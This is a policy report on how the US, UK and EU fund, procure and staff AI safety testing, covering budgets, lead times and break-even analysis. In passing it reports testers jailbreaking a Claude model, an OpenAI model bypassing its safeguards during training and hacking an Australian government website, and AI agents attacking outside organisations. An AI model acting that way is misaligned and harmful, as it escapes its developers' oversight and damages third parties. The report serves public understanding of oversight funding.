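# How governments fund and procure AI safety tools at the pace of deployment

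## What do governments pay for when they pay for AI safety?

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm through misuse, malfunction or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Much of the expertise is in AI companies and universities, but since 2023 several governments have set up their own bodies to fund or do the work. They focus mostly on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Officials worry that such a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into computer networks with little human help.

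Some public money pays for research into new methods. Some pays for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or will do under pressure from a determined user. This includes the datasets, software and outside services that testers need. The rest pays for oversight capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, access and legal authority that let a public body check AI systems and act on what it finds.

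Here, an AI safety tool is any method, dataset, software or testing service that people use to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Some of what governments announce as AI safety spending is a borderline fit for that definition. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised an additional £120 million to the institute that tests AI models. The same package included £130 million for two schemes that use AI to defend computer systems, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Those schemes may weaken attacks that use AI, but officials can't use them to judge whether a given model is safe.

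### Research, testing and the power to act

The research agenda is long because basic questions remain open. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, names three: why larger models develop abilities that researchers fail to predict, how to protect models and the hardware they run on from theft and tampering, and what happens when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) interact. Public funders also pay for research on measurement. In September 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on how to test modern AI. The award pays for better testing methods, which others must then apply to particular models.

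Governments pay separately to apply AI safety tools. In November 2024, a unit inside NIST, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) summarises the test. The testers measured the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, checked how well its safeguards held, and compared it with an earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models. The new version had improved in every area. The testers also got past its safeguards with publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. The findings the government paid for covered only that version of the model at the time of testing.

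The unit that did this has had three names. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a change described in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Trump later ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported, and the unit's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI, still the more familiar name, tests models that companies submit voluntarily, and no company or federal agency is legally required to heed the results, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June 2026, a House committee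 advanced a bill to give the unit a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was also founded in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a research body inside government that tests the most powerful models before their release and funds safety research elsewhere. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer considers it more influential because its findings inform the work of regulators and of bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

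The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, stands out for its legal power. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

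The Office's first months of enforcement illustrate what oversight capacity consists of. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, and that a panel of scientific experts had advised the Office to send them. To do this, the EU needs people who can write such questions and judge the answers, and a law that backs the questions with penalties. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. A Commission official told the press that the Office will not apply the rules to a model still in testing unless the model gets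 out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

A government can have good tests and still lack this capacity. In 2026, CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the US administration imposed export controls on both, but Transformer found little sign that the test results shaped the decision.

### Why the market supplies too little

Companies already test their own models, and some sell testing to others. The argument for public funding is that companies will do less testing than society needs, and economists have three reasons to expect this.

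Knowledge about safety is, to begin with, close to a public good: one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and once it is public its producer cannot keep others from benefiting. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, work this out for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. Let B stand for the validity of a benchmark (how well its scores track what models can really do), I for the investment in it, V(B) for its value to society and C(I) for its cost. Society does best when investment continues until the last pound spent brings in exactly a pound of value:

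V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer collects only a fraction α of that value. Researchers, regulators and customers enjoy the rest without paying. The producer therefore stops at the point where

α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

and since α is less than 1, that point comes sooner. Invented numbers give a feel for the size of the gap. If the value of a benchmark grows with the square root of the money spent on it, and its producer captures 30% of the value, the producer will spend 9% of what would be best for society.

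The result follows from assuming that α is below 1, but nobody has measured α. Esposito and Zhang present data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for this kind of work, showing that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest tasks than for the easiest. This supports their separate claim that people able to write hard test items are scarce, but it doesn't show how much testing the market leaves undone.

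The public-good label also fits some tests better than others. Developers can train a model on published test items, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. A useful test of a frontier model therefore has to stay partly secret, and its owner can charge for its use. Only the results remain a public good, once someone publishes them. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend protecting live test items while making the procedures around them public, with sustained public or quasi-public investment.

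A different reason is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, The Straits Times reported. The site's owners had no part in the training run and no say in how much OpenAI spent on containing it. Kraprayoon makes a similar distinction. He expects companies to fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a self-driving car that crashes, and to neglect those for which nobody can easily assign blame. His main example is failures that arise from many agents interacting. He also expects companies to neglect basic research with no early commercial return and defences against foreign state attacks, which may take years to develop.

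Developers also know more about their models than customers can find out. A hospital choosing between two models can read the sales material and published scores, but it can't easily find out how either model behaves once someone has removed the safeguards. If buyers can't tell which developers are careful, a careful developer struggles to charge for its care and has less reason to take it. Published scores help only to a degree, because developers often fund or influence the benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang point out that choosing which abilities to include and when to retire a test can be enough to make a product look better. Public testing has narrowed such gaps before. Since 2017, NIST has ranked facial recognition software, which developers submit voluntarily, by how accurately it identifies people of different sex, age and racial background. Brookings proposes the same service for frontier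 models.

But customers want products that work, and Brookings itself argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market drives buyers away. It also cites a private security firm, Enkrypt AI, which found the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material. The shortage is therefore most credible where there is no paying customer. Even then, a shortage doesn't settle who should fix it. The public-good argument supports spending tax money on research that everyone can use, but harm to outsiders is an equally good reason to make developers liable for the damage or charge them for oversight.

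### Grants, contracts, in-house work and agreements

A government can get AI safety work done in four basic ways, which differ in who decides what the work is and what the government is entitled to at the end.

With a grant, the recipient proposes the work and the government pays for it without being owed a product. A university team might receive three years of funding to study why models deceive their users and find nothing of practical use. That is tolerable because the funder was paying for the attempt. Grants suit questions where nobody yet knows what form the answer will take. They need not be large or slow. The US National Science Foundation has two programmes for fast grants, EAGER and RAPID, which Kraprayoon would like to see used for AI security.

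Under a procurement contract, the government buys something defined, such as 500 test items on laboratory biology by the end of March, and can withhold payment if the supplier fails to deliver. The difficulty comes early, because officials must describe what they want before they can buy it. AI models change so fast that the description may be out of date by the time the supplier delivers.

In in-house work, the government hires the scientists, buys the computing power and runs the tests itself. UK AISI works this way. Its researchers were evaluating the latest generation of models in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A minister can assign a standing team to a new problem without writing a tender or judging proposals, but the government has to pay the team's salaries whether or not there is a new problem.

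The remaining route is a cooperation agreement without payment. A developer gives a public body early access to a model, and the public body tests it and reports its findings. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does not mention payment in either direction. It says that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see the underlying abilities, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Public bodies can also cooperate with partners that don't build frontier models. Two months earlier, CAISI had teamed up with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

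Even when an agreement involves no payment, the government still pays its testers, and companies may contribute things of value. For the planned British biosecurity laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The terms were still unknown when TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* covered the announcement.

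Most projects combine these routes. For example, CAISI does in-house tests on models it obtains through cooperation agreements, and it may use methods that a university developed with a research award.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a public body identifying a need and having a usable tool or result. It is the measure by which grants, contracts, in-house teams and agreements can all be compared, whatever their other merits.

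It matters because tests wear out. In the model of Esposito and Zhang, the power of a single test item to tell good models from better ones is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c the capability of the best current models, and z the extent to which developers or models have already seen the item or prepared for it. The function φ peaks when difficulty and capability match. As models improve, c pulls away from θ and the item stops telling anyone anything. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum of these values over all its items, and the random error in its scores has a variance proportional to 1/B², so a benchmark that has lost half its validity gives scores with four times the random variance. This can happen quickly. AI systems overtook human performance on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, within eighteen months of its introduction. Had a government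 spent a year procuring a test pitched at the models of the day it placed the order, and had models outgrown that level at the same speed, it would have had six months of use from its purchase.

Lead time depends on which start date is used. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The duties on providers had begun to apply more than a year earlier, in August 2025. The end date can be just as hard to determine. The US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found no change by November, so outsiders can no longer see when a result was ready.

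The Commerce Department announced the American institute on 1 November 2023. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and published its report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, a little over a year after the announcement. Its next report, on OpenAI's o1 model, followed 29 days later. The two tests probably overlapped, so 29 days is only a rough measure of how long the second one took. But the institute had spent most of that first year getting set up and securing access to the models, and it did not have to do either again for o1.

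## How far do public budgets lag behind AI deployment?

CAISI published its second test 29 days after its first, but funding for such tests comes from annual budgets that officials start planning more than a year ahead. When an agency requests an increase through the regular budget process, the money takes about 18 months to arrive if Congress finishes on time. Congress missed the deadline for its last two budgets.

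AI companies replace their best models far more often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index of general capability, and the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. Tests last longer, but not long enough for public budgets to keep up. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. Epoch had corrected or removed faulty problems during that time, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain so large a rise.

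### From request to spending

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and takes its name from the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides from March 2026, show how NIST gets its money:

1. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to the department's priorities.
2. Commerce submits its request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, which does the same for the president's priorities.
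3. The president sends a budget to Congress.
4. House and Senate committees write separate bills, and the two chambers reconcile them.
5. The president signs the result into law.
6. NIST draws up a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews.

When Gates and Szakal presented the slides, three budgets were in progress. The fiscal 2026 spending plan was still under review almost halfway through that year. OMB was still working on the 2027 budget, and work on the 2028 budget was scheduled for the same year. NIST therefore has to draft its 2028 request before it knows what it will get for 2027.

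The federal response to two new AI models that spring is the clearest example of how long this takes in practice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a government largely unprepared for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House put together a task force within days, but the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

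Suppose NIST had decided in early April 2026 that it needed a few million dollars for new cyber tests, and had to wait for the fiscal 2028 request.

| Event | Date | Months after the need |
|---|---|---|
| NIST identifies the need | early April 2026 | 0 |
| Fiscal 2028 begins | 1 October 2027 | 18 |
| Congress sends the budget to the president, if it is as late as for fiscal 2026 | late January 2028 | nearly 22 |
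| The spending plan is still under review, as it was for fiscal 2026 | late March 2028 | nearly 24 |

The third and fourth dates assume that Congress and the executive branch follow the same timetable as they did for the 2026 budget. The House passed that package on 8 January 2026 and the Senate a week later, and it reached the president on 22 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). Even in the best case of 18 months, the top place on Epoch's index would change hands about eleven times at the median rate.

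FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated even faster. Epoch launched the problems in July 2025, two months after the president proposed his 2026 budget, so the fiscal 2027 request was the first that could have taken them into account. Epoch declared them saturated before fiscal 2027 began.

The delay applies to increasing a budget, though, and much less to using the existing one in a new way. CAISI's testers were already on the payroll in April 2026 and could start testing a new model without waiting for Congress, but they couldn't hire a second team or buy much more computing power.

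Congress can fund a new need without waiting for the next budget request by adding money to a bill it is already writing, and in spring 2026 the 2027 bills were still open. On 21 April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations sent House appropriators a letter asking for more money for NIST and CAISI, without naming an amount (ARI, 2026). Some signatories had an interest in the outcome, including Carnegie Mellon University, which already had NIST funding for research on testing. The House committee voted on its bill three weeks later, so anyone who wanted that draft to account for Mythos had very little time.

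### The 2027 budget, so far

The House moved quickly by its own standards. Its Appropriations Committee approved the bill that funds NIST by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee published its version on 12 November, six weeks into fiscal 2027, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). The first page of that draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) still has "June" where the date should go, which suggests the committee had planned to publish it months earlier.

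Neither bill has become law. Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began, and a stopgap law signed on 2 September extended programme funding to 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that, in mid-November, the Senate committee's chair had not said whether or when it would meet to debate its bills. A senior Democratic appropriator said the two chambers still had to agree on overall totals, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

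Under a stopgap at last year's level, the increase that the president requested for CAISI in April 2026 has probably not begun, and the centre's final amount remains undecided. For fiscal 2026, Federal Budget IQ found CAISI's figure in the joint explanatory statement that accompanied the spending package. If Congress does the same again, the final amount will appear only when the two chambers agree.

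The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly below the president's request and 14% below the 2026 level, according to a second *NIST Budget Update* by Gates and Szakal (2026), from June. The figures have no separate line for CAISI. The Senate bill totals $81.06 billion across all the departments and agencies it covers, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields that the committee's recommendation for NIST supports.

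NIST's total budget is a poor guide to how much money goes to AI testing. The budget rose by about 60% between fiscal 2025 and 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million. Almost all of the increase, $663 million, went to outside projects that members of Congress chose, while funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by about 1.5%.

### CAISI's budget

Officials, lawmakers and outside groups give very different figures for CAISI, partly because they are counting different things.

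| Annual amount | What it represents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | In force, and roughly continued by the stopgap |
| $11.0m | NIST's starting point for the planned increase | NIST's own estimate |
| About $15m | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | Operating money in fiscal 2026 |
| $20m | Level named in H.R. 9363 for fiscal 2027–2032 | House committee approved it; not law |
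| $27m or $28m | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Awaiting Congress |
| $26m | IFP's estimate for a limited centre | Proposal |
| $84m | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | Proposal |
| $100m | Amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and capped CAISI's share at $10 million. CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Its regular budget did not grow while the models it tests improved greatly. NIST's starting point of $11.0 million is slightly above the cap, perhaps because NIST adds money from the rest of its AI budget.

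The two versions of the president's request differ by $1 million, probably because they count different increases. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, the president asked for $17.0 million more for all of NIST's AI work, of which $16.053 million would expand CAISI and $0.947 million would cover adjustments to the existing budget. The committee's figure of $27 million is $11 million plus only the CAISI expansion. Gates and Szakal appear to have added the full $17.0 million to get $28.0 million.

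IFP's figure of $15 million includes $5 million of borrowed money. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects, lent CAISI $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts half of the loan towards each year. The loan period ended on 30 September 2026, just as the stopgap froze CAISI's regular appropriation. Unless CAISI carried over some of the loan or found other money, its operating budget fell by about a third on 1 October, from $15 million to $10 million.

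CAISI may also have to repay some or all of the loan. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund began requiring at least 50% repayment on new investments in February 2024 and began to favour full repayment in May 2025. If the 50% minimum applied to its loan, CAISI would owe $5 million, half a year's appropriation. Lawmakers have noticed the problem. One of the amendments to H.R. 9363 that sponsors withdrew in June would have authorised reimbursement of loans, according to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting.

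### H.R. 9363 as a funding measure

H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a basis in law, but the bill is an authorisation, which permits a programme and names a spending level without providing money. Each year, CAISI would still need a separate law, called an appropriation, to fund it.

Even as a signal to the appropriators, $20 million is low, at $7 million less than the president has requested for the first year the bill covers. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the issue to endanger the bill. Obernolte had also tried to remove a limit on the number of technical experts, but the committee unanimously approved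 the bill with both the limit and the $20 million unchanged.

At the July hearing, Obernolte repeated that the true need was closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources but gave no figure. FedScoop's report suggests broad support, since the committee's leading Democrat had said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. So far, this support hasn't brought CAISI any more money. The committee praised CAISI's work, but a different committee writes the spending bill and must find the money within a fixed total.

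### What the requested increase would buy

The president's request would pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work. IFP puts the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so 34 would cost roughly $12 million. That would leave about $4 million of CAISI's increase for computing power, outside contractors and everything else.

Not all of this money is for safety. The request describes the increase as a way to speed up AI innovation and spread American AI abroad, and the planned work includes assessing Chinese models as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The House Science Committee's briefing paper divides the increase into $11 million for evaluating AI systems and $5 million for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations of them. CAISI is no longer allowed to publish its assessments, so it is unclear what the $5 million would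 now pay for.

The increase would also come at the expense of neighbouring programmes. The AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million, while the budget for quantum technology would fall from $90 million to $62 million and the one for biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million. Some of the lost biotechnology work may have little to do with AI, but testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon depends on biologists skilled in laboratory measurement, and the cut could make them harder to find within NIST.

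IFP argues that the request is out of date because officials prepared it before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out. IFP's own estimate of $84 million has a different weakness, which is that it assumes most tests will last many years before they need major updates. On that assumption, CAISI could hire many engineers at the start to develop evaluations and standards, and later move them to other work. Developing evaluations and standards is the most expensive of the four kinds of work IFP priced, at $24.6 million a year.

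This may be true of secure computers, testing procedures and the software that runs a test. It seems less likely to be true of the test questions, given what happened to FrontierMath. A test for a dangerous ability keeps some value after models have mastered it, because the result still shows that the danger exists. But officials will need harder questions to find out how much more dangerous the next model is. If CAISI has to replace its questions every 14 months or so, much of the upfront cost that IFP expects will keep recurring.

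### Money outside the annual budget

The executive branch has faster ways to find money, and CAISI needs little enough that some of these methods could make a difference.

NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI from other laboratory work. IFP puts NIST's main research account at about $1.1 billion and says roughly 70% of it is flexible. That total seems too high a base for estimating what NIST could move, because it includes projects that Congress has assigned to outside organisations. Gates and Szakal give a figure of $843.9 million for NIST's laboratories in fiscal 2026. If 70% of that is flexible, about 3% of the flexible money would cover CAISI's entire $17 million increase, but it would come from laboratories that already face a cut.

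The Commerce Department also has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for computers or for building a set of tests, but it is poorly suited to salaries, which recur every year. Other federal agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff, but IFP considers these two options too small to support even its limited version of the centre.

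Another loan from the Technology Modernization Fund looks less likely. The House and Senate bills would each give the fund $5 million for 2027, half of what it lent to CAISI alone. The White House has instead proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year in unused money to the fund, with OMB's approval.

Congress could also create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropists could support CAISI's work. IFP wants the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships, while appropriations continue to fund core testing. The foundation would require a separate law and would let AI companies contribute to the body that tests their models.

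None of these routes has to follow the 18-month calendar, so the calendar is a weaker excuse than it first appears. An administration that considered AI testing urgent could have used one of them to move several million dollars within the fiscal year.

### Other governments and AI companies

The British government has announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, worth about $156 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. That is more than the $120 million that H.R. 9363 would authorise for CAISI over six years. The British figure is not an annual budget, but even if UK AISI spread it over four years, it would come to $39 million a year, nearly four times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. The EU is easier to compare by staff. Its evaluation unit began enforcement with 36 people, and the US request would add 34 posts.

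IFP finds a much starker contrast with Britain by comparing shares of total government spending. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing centre if it devoted the same share of its budget to it as Britain does. This comparison reflects priorities to some extent, but it is a poor measure of how much money the American centre needs. Testing a given model costs roughly the same in London as in Washington, and having a larger army and pension system doesn't increase the number of tests the American government needs.

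AI companies spend far more than any of these bodies. The largest American technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. But this money pays mainly for training models and serving customers, and a public tester can learn a lot about a model without being able to build one. It would therefore be fairer to compare public budgets with what the companies spend on tests and safeguards. That spending is hard to isolate, because the same work often makes a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell.

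Companies' gifts to public bodies are also difficult to value. OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's planned biosecurity laboratory credits of up to $260 million at the same exchange rate, 26 times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. That is presumably the price a customer would pay. Providing the service may cost the companies much less, and the laboratory can't use credits to pay its scientists.

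## How much is worth spending, and how does officials' understanding of the risk change it?

The amounts in dispute in Washington, from CAISI's $10 million a year to the $100 million that some lawmakers would prefer, are small compared with the damage officials fear from AI. That alone doesn't justify them, because a government can still waste money on a very unlikely danger or on tests that nobody uses. When analysts can't say how likely a harm is, they can use break-even analysis to work out how likely it would have to be for the spending to pay for itself.

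Suppose a programme costs C. Let p be the chance that a certain harm occurs if the government does nothing, L the loss if it does occur, and r the share of the expected loss that the programme removes, whether by making the harm less likely or by making it less damaging. The expected loss is p × L, so the programme pays for itself if

p × r × L ≥ C

and the lowest probability at which it does so is

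p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and would cut the risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth (all three numbers are invented). It breaks even if the disaster has a 10% chance of happening. Two officials may agree about everything else, including how good the research is, and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about that chance. One who puts it at 2% expects a benefit of $2 billion and turns the programme down, while one who puts it at 20% expects $20 billion and approves it.

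The answer is just as sensitive to r and L. For the same $10 billion, the break-even probabilities are:

| Share of the risk removed | Loss of $100bn | Loss of $1tn | Loss of $10tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never breaks even | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

The official who believes the risk is 2% has much less reason to refuse spending on the scale of CAISI's budget. If that 2% covers a decade, the risk is roughly 0.2% a year, and the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster is $2 billion a year. CAISI's $10 million appropriation then pays for itself if a year of testing removes 0.5% of the risk. The $84 million centre that IFP proposes would have to remove 4.2%, and someone could reasonably doubt that testing achieves that much. For an official who puts the risk ten times higher, the larger centre would have to remove only 0.42%.

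### How large the loss could be

Most plausible AI accidents would cost far less than $1 trillion. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) refers to scenarios that Jackson and a colleague built from past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with losses from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest would fall well short of a national catastrophe. Jackson worries that there could be enough such accidents to use up a good part of what AI adds to the economy.

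For frequent accidents, the expected number per year replaces p. If a country had 20 a year at $500 million each, the annual loss would be $10 billion, and a programme that prevented 1% of it would be worth $100 million a year. These figures are invented too, but officials could eventually replace them with real ones from accident records, which don't exist for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

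Jackson also gives a reason to expect a ceiling on r, at least for prevention. He cites Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack for catching errors. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. If Perrow is right, some money should go to limiting the damage, for example by helping a hospital or a power grid keep running when an AI system fails. There may also be cheap improvements left to make. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

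Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrives at much larger sums because he includes the chance that AI kills everyone. In his two worst cases, described by Gilson (2026), someone uses AI to engineer a supervirus, or a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. A rough calculation shows why the sums are so large. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million or more, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones also says that investing 5% a year could be justified if the danger arrives within two decades, depending on how effective the investment is.

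In most versions of Jones's full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. For the United States, 1% is roughly $310 billion, or 31,000 times CAISI's appropriation. The comparison is a poor guide to what CAISI should get, because a testing centre could not use that much money and Jones's result depends on finding effective ways to spend it. In the rough calculation above, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth 5% of GDP a year, so a programme that removed only a tenth of it would be worth 0.5%. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

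RAND, an American research organisation, published a break-even analysis of a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness on 12 March 2026. The study examines whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 RAND report used similar logic to examine what must be true for different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth their cost.

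With this method, analysts don't have to defend a single probability that their critics will reject. But a wide enough range of plausible assumptions will nearly always include some that justify a programme's cost, so officials also need to know how much of the range supports the spending and which assumption would change the answer if it were wrong. Trustworthiness is usually a broader term than safety and tends to include reliability and privacy, so part of the return on research on trustworthiness may come from products that people are more willing to use.

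### When nobody knows how well the research works

Estimates of r are close to guesswork, because a disaster that doesn't happen leaves no record of what prevented it. That alone isn't a reason to refuse the money. Suppose an official sees an 80% chance that the $10 billion programme achieves nothing and a 20% chance that it halves the risk. On average it removes 10% of the risk, as in the first example, and the average is a sensible guide for a government that funds many programmes.

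But it is a good reason to start small. Suppose the same official puts the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 5%. The full programme then has an expected benefit of $5 billion, less than its $10 billion cost. Suppose also that a $100 million pilot could show whether the research works, with a one in five chance of a good result. After a good result, the full programme would be worth $25 billion, or $15 billion more than it costs. The pilot is therefore worth $3 billion on average, thirty times its price. Real pilots take time and give less clear results, but with a margin that wide, even a fairly unreliable one would be worth paying for.

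Averages can mislead when p and r are connected. The most dangerous models may also be the hardest to test. Suppose an official gives equal odds to two possibilities. Either the chance of disaster is 18% and research would remove 2% of the risk, or the chance is 2% and research would remove 18%. Both p and r average 10%, which would exactly meet the threshold, but the expected benefit is $3.6 billion in either case, about a third of the cost.

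Another objection is that there may not be enough good researchers to spend the money on. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year for a technical employee, $10 billion over five years would pay for about 5,700 people. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when it began enforcement. Even if half the money went on computing power, the programme would have to hire thousands of people away from companies and universities. Some of the money would only raise the pay of people who already do this work.

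If the best projects are funded first, a programme can pass the break-even test and still be too big. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 12% chance of happening, and the first $5 billion of spending removes 8% of that risk while the next $5 billion removes only 2% more. The full programme costs $10 billion and prevents $12 billion in expected losses, so it passes. But the first half prevents $9.6 billion of those losses, and the second half prevents only $2.4 billion for its $5 billion cost. Officials should therefore ask what the next dollar would achieve, as well as whether the whole programme breaks even.

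Delay also lowers r. Suppose the disaster is equally likely to happen at any time in the next five years, and the research would remove 10% of the risk from the day officials start using it. If they take two years to start, which is about how long NIST can wait for a budget increase, only three-fifths of the risk remains. The research then removes 6% of the original risk, and the break-even probability rises from 10% to nearly 17%. Delay alone can therefore prevent the research from paying for itself.

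### What officials know about AI

Officials rarely write down a value for p, but they have views about how dangerous AI is. Better understanding could move those views in either direction. A well-briefed minister might conclude that a feared ability is still years away and spend the money elsewhere. Alarm only pushes officials towards doing more, and it can rise without anyone learning much about AI.

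Both may have been at work among American local officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about six points by chance. The share who were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who were optimistic fell from 37% to 22%.

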